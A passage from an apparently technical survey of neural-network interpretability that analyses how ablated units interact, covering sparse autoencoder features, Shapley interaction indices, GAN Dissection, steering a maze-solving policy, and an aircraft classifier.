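They call other pairs redundant because removing the second head added little damage, and they explain this by saying the heads compensate for each other. But compensation would make the combined damage super-additive, and here it is sub-additive. A chain is a more natural explanation if the heads are in different layers. If they are in the same layer, both may serve a later step that needs both.

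The measure matters here too. Jain and colleagues measured the disruption from removing heads with the KL divergence, which expresses how far the output probabilities have moved. For small changes, it is about half the weighted variance that Gong and colleagues used to measure the size of a head's effect. Doubling every change in the scores therefore multiplies it by four. The next table shows what happens when two heads cause changes of equal size that simply add:

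| Direction of the two changes | Joint length ÷ sum of lengths | Joint KL ÷ sum of KLs |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 | 2 |
| Unrelated | 0.71 | 1 |
| Opposite | 0 | 0 |

Two heads that shift the scores in the same direction look super-additive on the KL divergence even when they don't interact. Measuring the length of the change in scores makes heads that shift them in unrelated directions look sub-additive. Only the signed change in a fixed score, such as the logit difference, gives an interaction of zero in all three cases.

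Sparse features can also be called redundant without any ablation, by comparing the features themselves. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts two features as redundant when they add nearly the same direction to the network's activations, with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Some of these pairs respond to quite different inputs, so one feature is inactive where the other is active. Removing an inactive feature does nothing, so on any one input, removing both features does the same damage as removing the active one, and the pair's interaction is zero.

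In the terms used here, the reported results translate as follows:

| Study | Term | Reported result | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendiukhov | Redundant | Joint effect below the sum | Negative, if the standardizing didn't cause it |
| Tzanakakis and colleagues | Positive epistasis | Joint damage above the sum | Positive |
| Jain and colleagues | Redundant | Second removal adds little | Negative |
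| Jain and colleagues | Synergistic | Joint damage well above either single damage | Positive only if also above the sum |
| *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* | Redundant | Nearly the same output direction | Zero if never active together |

None of the negative results in the table is evidence of a backup. The DNABERT-2 rows are the best candidates, because each unit in a pair became far more important once the other was ablated.

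## Subsets of sparse features: how much pairs explain

The two strongly interacting rows in DNABERT-2 came from a shortlist of ten. Without a shortlist, the number of pairs soon becomes unmanageable. A sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features has 8,192 × 8,191 / 2 = 33,550,336 pairs. At 100 runs a second, testing every pair on a single input would take almost four days, and testing every triple would take about 29 years.

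Most of those runs would be wasted on inactive features. If 32 features are active at a token position, only 496 pairs can matter there. But different features are active at other positions and on other inputs, and each extra feature doubles the number of possible subsets. Experimenters therefore either test a few chosen combinations or remove random subsets and fit a formula to the results. In three language models, adding up the features' separate effects predicted most of what happened when random subsets were removed, and terms for pairs usually accounted for most of the rest.

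### Cheaper than testing every pair

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris point out that an experimenter who doesn't measure interactions is assuming they are zero. They suggest removing a whole group of units together and comparing the damage with the sum of the damages from removing each unit alone. For 16 units this takes only 18 runs, including one with the network intact. It would detect the interaction among the three units in the earlier max(a, b, c) example, which pair tests miss. A difference means that some units in the group interact, but it doesn't identify which ones. Interactions can also cancel, leaving no difference.

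Another way to reduce the number of runs is to test pairs only where the result could change a decision. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) looked for small sets of features that reproduce a language model's output. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but lets each feature write to several later layers. They ranked the features with a fast gradient-based estimate, then tested each feature near the cut-off with only eight partners. A feature moved up the ranking if it and a partner together restored more performance than the sum of what each restored alone.

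On the name-completion task with 50 features per prompt, this lowered the KL divergence from the full model's output from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma-2-2B. The simple ranking needed about 75 features to do as well. The gain shrank to 0.01 in both models with 100 features and disappeared with 200. Pair tests were therefore worth the extra computation only when the set had to be very small. They also favored features that depend on each other over backups, because they measured restored performance instead of damage.

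### Fitting a formula to random subsets

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, studied much larger combinations. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and one token position. They kept each feature with probability 1/2, subtracted the contributions of the others, and ran the remaining layers. They left the rest of the activation at that position unchanged, including the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 features gives the normal output. They usually measured a logit difference.

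Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets. Ma and colleagues ran 384 per prompt, fitted two formulas to 256 of them, and tested the formulas on the other 128. The first-order formula has 17 coefficients, a constant and one value for each feature:

prediction = constant + sum of the values of the kept features

The pairwise formula adds a term for each of the 120 pairs, which counts when both features are kept. To measure how far a formula falls short, Ma and colleagues define the *additivity residual*:

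residual = mean squared error of the best formula ÷ variance of the output across subsets

A first-order residual of 0.05 means that the features' separate values account for 95% of the variation, and interactions among two or more features account for the other 5%. The formula's typical error is then √0.05, or about 22%, of the typical spread between subsets.

For max(a, b), one of the two-unit examples from the start, the output is 0 if both units are missing and 1 otherwise. The best first-order formula predicts 0.25 with neither unit, 0.75 with one, and 1.25 with both. It is off by 0.25 every time, so the mean squared error is 0.0625. Dividing this by the variance, 0.1875, gives a residual of 1/3. The residual for min(a, b) is also 1/3, because its errors differ only in sign and squaring removes the sign. An additivity residual therefore can't distinguish backups from a chain. Even for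 a perfect pair of backups, separate values for the two units explain two thirds of the variation.

### Results in 18 settings

Ma and colleagues tested Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six tasks: copying a name, matching a verb to its subject, choosing a pronoun, completing a fact, completing a sentence with the right name, and comparing numbers. The median first-order residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082 across the 18 combinations of model and task.

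Pair terms improved the predictions in all 18 settings. The rank correlation between predicted and measured outputs rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959 on average. The test subset that the first-order formula ranked best fell short of the actual best by 2.7% of the range between the best and worst subsets, compared with 0.5% for the pairwise formula. Formulas with 120 random three-feature terms in place of the pair terms did worse in every setting, so the improvement didn't come only from having more coefficients. Pairs removed between 69% and 83% of the residual for completing facts, but only 28% for comparing numbers in Gemma.

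Ma and colleagues also tested whether the small residuals depend on the features themselves. They replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that cover the same directions and add up to the same total. With three contributions, for example, one such mixture replaces d₁ with (2d₂ + 2d₃ − d₁)/3 and changes d₂ and d₃ in the same way. The learned features had a lower median residual in all 18 settings, although sometimes only just:

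| Model and task | Learned features | Random mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.063 | 0.178 |
| Gemma, name completion | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.065 | 0.066 |

Mixing can matter, for example, if the later layers square three quantities and add the squares, and each feature changes only one of the three. Removing a feature then has the same effect whichever others are missing. A mixture changes all three quantities, so the effect of removing it depends on what else is gone. The lower residuals suggest that the learned features separate the model's computation better than arbitrary mixtures do. Ma and colleagues didn't compare the learned features with neurons.

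### When single removals are enough

If the first-order residual is exactly zero, a feature has the same effect whatever else is missing, so removing features one at a time is enough. A small residual doesn't guarantee this. A feature's fitted value averages its effect over runs in which about half of the other features were missing, whereas a single removal measures its effect with all the others intact.

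Consider a network whose output is the sum of 14 units worth 1 each, plus max(a, b) for two further units also worth 1. The best first-order formula gives *a* and *b* a value of 0.5 each, and its residual is

0.0625 / (14 × 0.25 + 0.1875) = 0.017

This is close to the lowest residual that Ma and colleagues found. The formula would rank random subsets very well, yet removing *a* or *b* alone would do no damage. A small residual is therefore good evidence that separate effects predict what a typical random subset does, but poor evidence that no feature backs up another.

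The residual also depends on the layer. The 18 settings used fairly late layers, which leave little computation in which features could interact. At layer 8 of Mistral the residual for completing facts was 0.27, compared with 0.06 at layer 24. In GPT-2 small, the residual for copying fell from 0.30 at layer 4 to 0.01 at layer 10. The early figures are close to 1/3, the residual for a network that consists only of two backups. The residual fell with depth in eight of nine detailed comparisons. It also fell in eight of nine for the random mixtures, so part of the decline comes from the shorter path to the output. Removing only half of each contribution lowered the residual in eight of nine settings, as one would expect if curvature in the later layers causes the interactions.

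Separate effects were much less useful in a test of steering, which means adding feature directions to change a model's behavior. Ma and colleagues took 16 published directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer. They added random combinations of these directions while the model answered 1,400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects. They fitted the formulas to the model's accuracy with 512 combinations and tested them on another 512.

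| Formula | Residual | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.642 | 0.5874 |
| Pairwise | 0.389 | 0.7790 |

Here the separate effects account for only about a third of the variation. One reason may be that the directions act at different layers, so the earlier ones change the activations that the later ones act on. Another may be the cut-off in accuracy, as in the digit classifier. The pairwise formula ranked new combinations worse than the first-order formula in four of the 14 subjects, including law and mathematics.

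### Three units that matter only together

Pairs can miss an effect completely when it takes three units to produce it. The standard example is three-way XOR, in which each of three units is 0 or 1 and the right answer is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Changing any one unit changes the answer. The table shows how often the network is right when some units are intact and the rest take either random values or the opposite of their original values:

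| Units intact | Others random | Others reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

With random replacements, if all three units start out ablated, restoring one or two of them brings no improvement, so all single effects and all pair interactions are zero. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that a single number per pair can't describe how units work together.

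The failure depends on the starting point. Removing any one unit from the intact network lowers accuracy by 50 points, so single ablations are enough to find all three. Removing a second unit does no further damage, so every pair is sub-additive. A chain of three steps would give the same results, so we can't tell XOR from a chain using that column alone.

A pairwise formula fitted to random subsets would also mislead. With random replacements, it explains 6/7 of the variation, even though no pair has any effect without the third unit. A good pairwise fit therefore doesn't prove that a mechanism works in pairs. With reversed values, which activation patching could produce, the formula explains none of the variation (a residual of 1).

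### Averaging over contexts

A unit's effect depends on which other units are present, so one remedy is to average its effect over the possibilities. Lloyd Shapley proposed such an average in 1953 for dividing a game's winnings among its players. To apply it to a network, we ablate every unit and then restore them one at a time. A unit's *Shapley value* is the improvement from restoring it, averaged over every possible order. These values add up to the total damage from ablating all the units. In max(a, b), the first unit restored produces the whole improvement, and each unit is first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2, whereas single ablation gives both zero.

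The *Shapley interaction index* extends this to pairs. Let v(T) be the performance when only the units in T are intact. For units A and B, and a set T of other units, the calculation takes

Δ(T) = v(T, A and B) − v(T and A) − v(T and B) + v(T)

and averages it over the possible sets T, giving each size of T the same total weight. Δ measures improvement instead of damage, so when T contains all the other units, Δ(T) equals −I(A,B). With three units, the index is the average of two cases, one with the third unit missing and one with it intact.

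| Working network requires | Damage from removing one | I(A,B) | Shapley value | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three units | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/2 |
| Any two of three | 0 | +1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | −1 | 1/3 | +1/2 |
| All three, in XOR with random replacements | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/6 | +1/4 |

Averaging helps in the first row, where removing one unit or a pair has no effect but the index is clearly negative. In the second row, averaging loses information. Two units work only together if the third is missing and can substitute for each other if it is present, and these opposite interactions average to zero. The Shapley values lose even more information, since they are the same in the first three rows.

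Indices also differ in how they treat effects that depend on three units together. The Shapley interaction index spreads the XOR effect over the pairs, while the Shapley–Taylor index, if calculated up to triples, assigns the whole effect to the triple and zero to the pairs. Aghilar and colleagues count both results as failures, but the zero is misleading only if the experimenter ignores the result for the triple.

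### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Aghilar and colleagues replace the average with a range. For each unit, they measure how much restoring it reduces the loss in every context, meaning every combination of the other units. They then use three of these gains, the smallest, the largest, and the gain when all the other units are ablated, to define

unique part = smallest gain

redundant part = gain with the others ablated − smallest gain

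synergistic part = largest gain − gain with the others ablated

The three parts add up to the largest gain. In max(a, b), a unit's gain is 1 by itself and 0 once the other is present, so its parts are 0, 1 and 0. In min(a, b) they are 0, 0 and 1, and in a + b they are 1, 0 and 0. Each XOR unit has a synergistic part of 1/2, and its other parts are 0. The split distinguishes some cases that have the same Shapley value, but not all. For example, the parts are 0, 0 and 1 both in a network that needs any two of three units and in one that needs all three, although only the first can lose a unit without damage.

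Aghilar and colleagues applied the split to ten attention heads from the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. They replaced heads with their average outputs, ran all 1,024 combinations, and measured the logit difference. Each head therefore has 512 contexts. The table shows five of the ten:

| Head | Role | Gain with other nine ablated | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
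| L9H9 | Name mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| L8H6 | Steers attention away from "John" | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 1.14 |

Six of the ten heads had a positive unique part, so restoring them helped in every context. These were the four heads that steer attention and two that help detect the repeated name. The three name movers had negative unique parts, so restoring each of them did harm in at least one context.

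Vaidyanathan and colleagues and Aghilar and colleagues got different results for L9H9 because they restored it differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted the head's output from the original prompt. That output already favored the right name, and inserting it raised the logit difference by 2.575. Aghilar and colleagues let the head calculate its own output while the heads that normally guide it were ablated, and without that guidance it contributed nothing useful.

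They conclude that activation patching would miss L9H9 and L10H0, because these heads produce no gain by themselves but have large synergistic parts. This is true of restoring one head while the other nine are ablated. Most experimenters instead remove one head from the intact network, and the split doesn't show the gain in that case.

The redundant part can also be large for reasons unrelated to backups. For L9H6, 1.21 of the 1.37 comes from a context in which the head does harm. When Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to all 26 heads of the circuit, the two negative name movers had the highest redundant parts, at 3.07 and 2.70. In a test with eight inputs whose roles were known, the method's scores for pairs correlated at 0.91 with the true synergistic pairs but only 0.26 with the true redundant pair, so the method is a weak tool for finding units that replace each other.

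For each pair of heads, Aghilar and colleagues report the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy found in any context. Heads that steer attention were synergistic with L5H5, averaging 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy. This agrees with the sub-additive damage that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found, because when two heads depend on each other, restoring them is synergistic and removing them does sub-additive damage. L5H5 and L3H0, which both help detect the repeated name, had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy, so each may partly replace the other.

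Other results changed with the choice of heads. Among the ten heads, pairs of name movers averaged 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy, although Aghilar and colleagues describe them as mainly redundant. In the 26-head analysis, which counts one more head as a name mover, synergy averaged 0.203 and redundancy 0.236. Scores based on extremes are sensitive to such choices because a single unusual context can determine them.

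### Features from different training runs

Attention heads and neurons are fixed once a network is trained, but sparse features also depend on the training of the autoencoder, which starts from random weights. If another random start, or seed, produced different features, an interaction between two features might reflect the autoencoder as much as the network.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this with two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each setting, Li trained five autoencoders on the same layer from different seeds and paired each sampled feature with the feature in another autoencoder that had the closest direction. Li then removed the two features in separate runs and compared the changes in the network's output. Li counted the ablation as carrying over if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first.

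| Network and layer | Features per autoencoder | Matched pairs that carried over | Features that carried over to all four other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

None of 4,608 pairs carried over when Li shuffled the matches, and none carried over to an autoencoder whose directions were left random. The successes therefore reflect something that separate training runs have in common. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching directions still failed, because two features can point the same way and be active on different parts of an image.

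A feature in one autoencoder might also correspond to several in another, so Li replaced the single match with a weighted combination of all the second autoencoder's features. This raised the number of successes only from 304 to 345 of 2,560 at layer 6 of DINOv2, and from 1,790 to 1,852 at layer 11. The splitting of one feature into several therefore does not explain most of the failures.

The size of the autoencoder also matters. At layer 11 of DINOv2, 70% of matched ablations carried over with 3,072 features and 41% with 6,144. The network and the images were the same, so the difference comes from how each autoencoder divides the activations into parts. Removing any of these features still changes the network and has a measurable effect.

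Checking a feature against another seed need not take long. Li could usually predict the outcome by comparing what the two features add at the layer where they act, without running the later layers. The prediction was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the comparison added 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for the full test.

Li removed only one feature at a time, and no one has run the same test on interactions. An interaction involves two features, and each would need a counterpart in the other autoencoder. If features had counterparts independently, both members of a pair would have one about 1% of the time in the first setting, 17% in the second and 49% in the third.

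## Removing and adding objects in generated images

In a network that generates images, an experimenter can see which part of the picture an ablation changes. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) removed channels from such networks at chosen locations and forced other channels on. Removing 20 of the 512 channels in one layer erased most of the people from pictures of conference rooms. In a network that generates pictures of churches, forcing on 20 channels added doors to buildings, but not to trees or the sky. The effect of a unit therefore depends on what else is active around it.

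### How the generator works

The networks were generative adversarial networks (GANs). During training, one network, the generator, turns random numbers into images, and a second network learns to tell these images from real photographs. The generator's weights change to make its images harder for the second network to distinguish from photographs. After training, the experimenter needs only the generator.

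These generators use 15 convolutional layers to turn 512 random numbers into a 256 × 256 pixel image. Most of the experiments changed layer 4, which has 512 channels, each an 8 × 8 grid of values. Each location in the grid corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels in the image, although later layers spread its influence beyond that block.

A tree channel in a classifier responds to trees already in the image. In a generator, a tree channel is active before the image exists, so it may help produce the tree. But it may also just be active whenever other channels produce one, and we can find out whether it helps only by intervening on it.

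### Matching units to objects

To find candidate channels, Bau and colleagues used a separate segmentation network, which labels each pixel of an image as tree, door, sky and so on. They enlarged each channel's map to the size of the image, marked the pixels where its value exceeded a cut-off, and measured how well the marked pixels matched the labeled ones:

IoU = (pixels both marked and labeled) / (pixels marked, labeled or both)

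IoU stands for intersection over union. If a channel marks 30 pixels, trees cover 50, and 20 pixels are in both, the IoU is 20/60 = 0.33. One channel in a dining-room generator matched tables of many shapes and colors with an IoU of 0.34 over 1,000 images. It was one of 31 channels in its layer that matched tables or parts of tables. A living-room generator had 65 channels for sofas.

### Forcing units off and on

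Let U be a set of channels and P a set of locations. To remove the units, Bau and colleagues set the values of U at P to zero. To insert them, they set each channel to a high constant k, its average value where the object is present. They left every other value in the layer unchanged and ran the remaining layers. The *average causal effect* of U on an object class is

effect = E[share of P showing the object after insertion] − E[share of P showing it after removal]

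where E is the average over random images and locations. They divided this by the object's usual share, so that rare objects can be compared with common ones.

The formula adds the gain from insertion to the damage from removal, so a high value doesn't show which of the two is large. Suppose trees normally cover 20% of the tested locations. Removing one set of units might lower this to 0%, while inserting it changes nothing. Removing another set might change nothing, while inserting it raises the coverage to 40%. Both sets have an effect of 20 points before the division, but only the first is necessary for the network to draw its trees.

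Since objects usually depend on several channels, the next task is to find a good set. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 channels out of 512, far too many to test. Bau and colleagues instead gave each channel a strength α between 0 and 1. If r is the channel's normal value, it becomes

removal: (1 − α) × r

insertion: α × k + (1 − α) × r

With r = 4, k = 10 and α = 0.25, removal gives 3 and insertion gives 5.5. Each channel's strength started in proportion to its IoU. An optimizer then adjusted all the strengths to increase the average causal effect, penalizing large strengths to keep the set small. Bau and colleagues then kept the 20 channels with the highest strengths.

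This search weakens many channels at once, so it can find units that substitute for each other, which the one-at-a-time search by Zhou and colleagues could miss. Suppose both units in the max(a, b) network output 1. Ablating them with strengths of 0.5 and 0.4 reduces the network's output to 0.6, and raising the second strength to 0.5 reduces it to 0.5, even though removing the second unit alone from the intact network would not change the output.

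The search also needs suitable locations, because most of a church image has no door and no room for one. Half of the locations it used already showed the object, and the other half would have shown it if every channel there were set to k.

### Which objects disappear

The more tree channels the experimenters removed, the fewer and smaller the trees became. In a follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed the 20 channels in layer 4 with the highest IoU for trees. Over 10,000 images, this reduced tree pixels by 53.3% and left the buildings intact. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other channels must also produce trees. Similarly, the activity of one window channel in a kitchen generator predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would have a large window, but the generator often produced large windows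 while this channel was inactive.

These results don't show whether the tree channels compensate for each other's removal. If their effects added, each would account for about 2.7% of the tree pixels on average, but Bau and colleagues don't report the damage from removing each one alone. Even if removing the channels together did more damage than the sum of removing each alone, the result would be ambiguous, because the segmentation network labels each pixel as either tree or not. Like accuracy, this labelling has a cut-off, so a tree can become less distinct without losing its label. The 2018 study also found that segmentation can be unreliable on unrealistic images, which an ablation may produce.

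Some objects were harder to remove than others. In conference rooms, ablating 20 channels chosen for each class erased most of the people, curtains or windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows in bedrooms were as hard to remove as tables and chairs in conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that objects are harder to remove when the generator has learned to treat them as less optional. Almost every conference room has chairs, and building codes require windows in bedrooms, so the generator may have learned to draw these objects every time.

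A simpler explanation is that more channels produce these objects. If 65 channels contribute to sofas, removing 20 leaves 45, whereas an object with only 20 channels would lose them all. To test this, an experimenter could remove channels until each object disappeared and compare how many it took. But a large number could mean either that the channels can replace one another or that each produces a different part of the object.

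Removing units can also improve the images. Bau and colleagues looked through the images that most activated each channel and picked out 20 channels associated with visible flaws. Removing them lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random channels gave a distance of 43.17. People preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random removals.

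### Why a door appears only on a building

Bau and colleagues inserted 20 door channels at a single location in layer 4 of the church generator. Although the inserted values were the same every time, the doors varied in size, angle and material to match the building. Where a door already existed, the insertion could enlarge it. At most locations, no door appeared. In 2020, Bau and colleagues repeated the test at every location in 10,000 images. Adding a door was easiest where there was already a window, and nearly impossible in trees or sky.

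An average over locations would hide this pattern. If an insertion adds 100 door pixels at 5 of the 64 locations and none at the other 59, the average is about 8 pixels, which looks like a weak effect everywhere instead of a strong one in a few places. Since the inserted values were identical, the effect of the door channels must depend on the other channels at that location and on neighboring locations.

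*On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short summary of the work, describes later layers as vetoing a door that doesn't fit. The researchers traced each insertion through the network and found that its effect increased up to layer 12 and was larger at the last internal layer near buildings than near trees or sky. This doesn't show whether something in the sky suppresses the door or whether the door lacks something that only a wall provides. The researchers leave open how the suppression works.

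Joint interventions could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose that door, wall and sky channels are each either 0 or 1. If a door needs a wall, the output is min(door, wall). If the sky suppresses it, the output is 1 only when the door channels are on and the sky channels are off. At a location in the sky, the results would be:

| Change | Door needs a wall | Sky suppresses the door |
|---|---|---|
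| Insert door channels | 0 | 0 |
| Insert door channels and remove sky channels | 0 | 1 |
| Insert door and wall channels | 1 | 0 |

Inserting the door channels alone gives the same result in both cases. Real generators could combine the two mechanisms.

### Compensation or what remains

Ablating the church generator's tree channels made walls and windows appear where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator had already computed the building behind the trees. The later layers might instead have filled the gap by extending the visible parts of the building. Checking whether the building channels are active at the trees' locations before ablation would help decide between these explanations.

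The same question arises for faces. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, trained a small generator on photographs of celebrities. It had 1,987 filters, each of which produces one channel. They estimated each filter's Shapley value for every pixel of 32 generated faces, grouped filters whose contributions had similar patterns, and set the outputs of whole groups to zero:

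| Group removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Brown hair | Blond hair |
| Blond hair | Brown hair |
| Teeth | A smile with closed lips |
| Eyes and teeth | A smile with closed lips and a dark patch around the eyes |

Dixit and colleagues say that the network adapted to the loss of the teeth filters and attribute this to adversarial training, which rewards realistic faces. They say the dark patch appears because eyes, unlike an open smile, have no simple alternative.

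However, the generator's weights don't change after an ablation and the second network is no longer used, so the only possible compensation is self-repair by later filters. The closed lips don't show that this happened. Suppose a pixel in the mouth has a brightness of 0.9, with 0.4 from lip filters and 0.5 from teeth filters. Removing the teeth filters leaves 0.4, and the pixel looks like part of a lip even though the lip filters' output hasn't changed. If the lip filters had instead supplied 0 while the teeth filters were active and 0.4 afterwards, the picture after the ablation would be the same, but the lip filters would have compensated. Recording their outputs in both runs would distinguish the two cases.

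The hair results can also be explained without compensation. If some filters darken the hair and others lighten it, removing the first group leaves lighter hair and removing the second leaves darker hair. Similarly, the dark patch could be what remains of an eye region without its eye filters. So a realistic ablated image is weak evidence of compensation, especially with only a few example faces.

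The last removal in the table is a joint ablation, but Dixit and colleagues don't report a result for removing the eye filters alone, so the interaction is unknown. They acknowledge that one can't tell from units' individual contributions whether two units overlap in function, and they leave the analysis of pairs to later work.

### Redirecting an agent in a maze

Changing a network at one location can also change what an agent does. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that takes a picture of a maze as input and outputs each step of a mouse looking for cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When it is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

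A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 values, or 32,768 values in total. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 with high values at the location of the cheese. When they set a single value in one of them, channel 55, to +5.5, the mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for targets far from the path to the top right corner.

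The measure of success was the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the shortest path to the target. For example, three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3) = 0.71. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, changing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647, and changing all 11 channels gave 0.695. With a probability of 0.647 at every step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without deviating only about 1.3% of the time.

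Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese besides these 11 channels.

### Steering and reliance

Forcing a unit on can show that it is able to change the behavior, but not that the network normally relies on it. Removing a unit can give a different result from forcing it on, as with the OR and AND gates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, similarly treats ablation as evidence that a unit is necessary for the inputs tested, and steering as evidence that it is sufficient in a particular context.

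The best evidence that the maze network relies on the 11 channels comes from activation patching. Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' values with those from another maze and checked the mouse's most likely action at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The network therefore uses the channels' information about the cheese, although the 11% suggests that they also carry something else. The channels may have mattered even in the 60% of cases where the action didn't change, because the new cheese location may have called for the same action.

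The contrast was weaker in a control experiment that covered all open squares in 30 mazes. Patching the 11 tracking channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese location was random and 0.88% when it was the same. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. The cheese location mattered only for the tracking channels, but most of the change from patching them occurred even when the location stayed the same.

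Adding and subtracting can also give different results. Mini and colleagues calculated how the whole layer's values changed when they put cheese in a maze, and called this change the cheese vector. They made a second vector by comparing mazes with and without a path to a square higher up in the top right.

| Vector | When added | When subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | No change in cheese-seeking | Much less cheese-seeking |
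| Top right corner | More movement toward the corner | No less movement toward the corner |

An experimenter who only added vectors would have concluded that the cheese vector was unimportant, and one who only subtracted them would have concluded that the corner vector was.

The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues used a different pair of tests on a scene classifier. Removing the 20 channels that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts lowered accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the layer's other 492 channels instead lowered it only to 77.7%. The classifier therefore relies on the 20 channels to recognize ski resorts, and they are nearly enough for that task when earlier layers are intact. But keeping only these 20 in the layer lowered accuracy over all 365 scene classes from 53.3% to 2.1%.

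Steering is especially weak evidence of reliance when it uses values that the network never normally produces. If a channel is always zero but has strong connections to the output, setting it to 5 would change the behavior, but removing it would have no effect on any input. Mini and colleagues chose the value +5.5 by trying a range of values on one maze. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered one language model to put verbs into the past tense and another to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change in the model's own activations between prompts with jumbled examples of the task and prompts with correct ones. Vectors the size of that typical change had little effect.

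*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up to the maze study, found the same problem in a game where the agent has to collect three keys and a gem. Most of the successful edits to a single location needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. Localized ablation worked within the normal range. In a maze with four arms, setting the activations in three of them to zero sent the agent into the fourth every time. This is better evidence that the network relies on these activations, but zero isn't a neutral value here, because activity around an object is normally strongly negative and rises to nearly zero once the agent has collected it. The zeros may therefore have indicated that nothing was left to collect in those arms.

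## An aircraft classifier: one location, every location, or the image itself

Changing one location in an image generator visibly changes the picture, but a classifier gives one answer for the whole image, so the effect of a localized ablation appears only in its scores. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) compared three kinds of removal in a network that identifies aircraft. Removing a sparse feature at the location where it was strongest lowered the correct answer's score by 0.007 on average. Removing it at every location lowered the score by 0.098, and blurring the matching patch of the image lowered it by 0.478. Most of the difference comes from how the network combines locations and from how much each method removes, so the larger drop from blurring doesn't show that the features are unimportant.

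### The network and the eight features

Sharma trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a standard convolutional network, to sort photographs of aircraft into 70 families, such as the Boeing 747. It classified 92.2% of test images correctly. Its last convolutional layer produces 768 channels on a 7 × 7 grid. The network averages each channel over the 49 locations, then uses the averages to calculate a score for each family.

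Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on the activations at single locations and picked eight features that responded to recognizable patterns, such as landing gear or cabin windows. For each feature, the experiments used the 50 locations in the test images where it was most active.

Some of those 50 locations share an image. The test set has about 1,000 images, or about 14 per family on average. For a feature that responds to the struts between a biplane's wings, 49 of the 50 locations were in images of a single family, the DH-82, so some images almost certainly appear several times. The 400 tests therefore provide less evidence than 400 independent tests would.

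To remove a feature, Sharma converted the activations into features, set one feature to zero, and converted the result back. The conversion itself introduces error, because the autoencoder captures 99.78% of the variance in the activations. The typical error is √0.0022, or about 5%, of the activations' standard deviation, which could exceed the effect of removing a single feature. Sharma therefore also ran the network on rebuilt activations with every feature intact, and measured the damage relative to that baseline.

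| Removal | Fall in right family's score | Fall with random feature or region | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature at its strongest location | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Feature at all 49 locations | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% |
| Blur a 3 × 3 region | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% |

### One location in forty-nine

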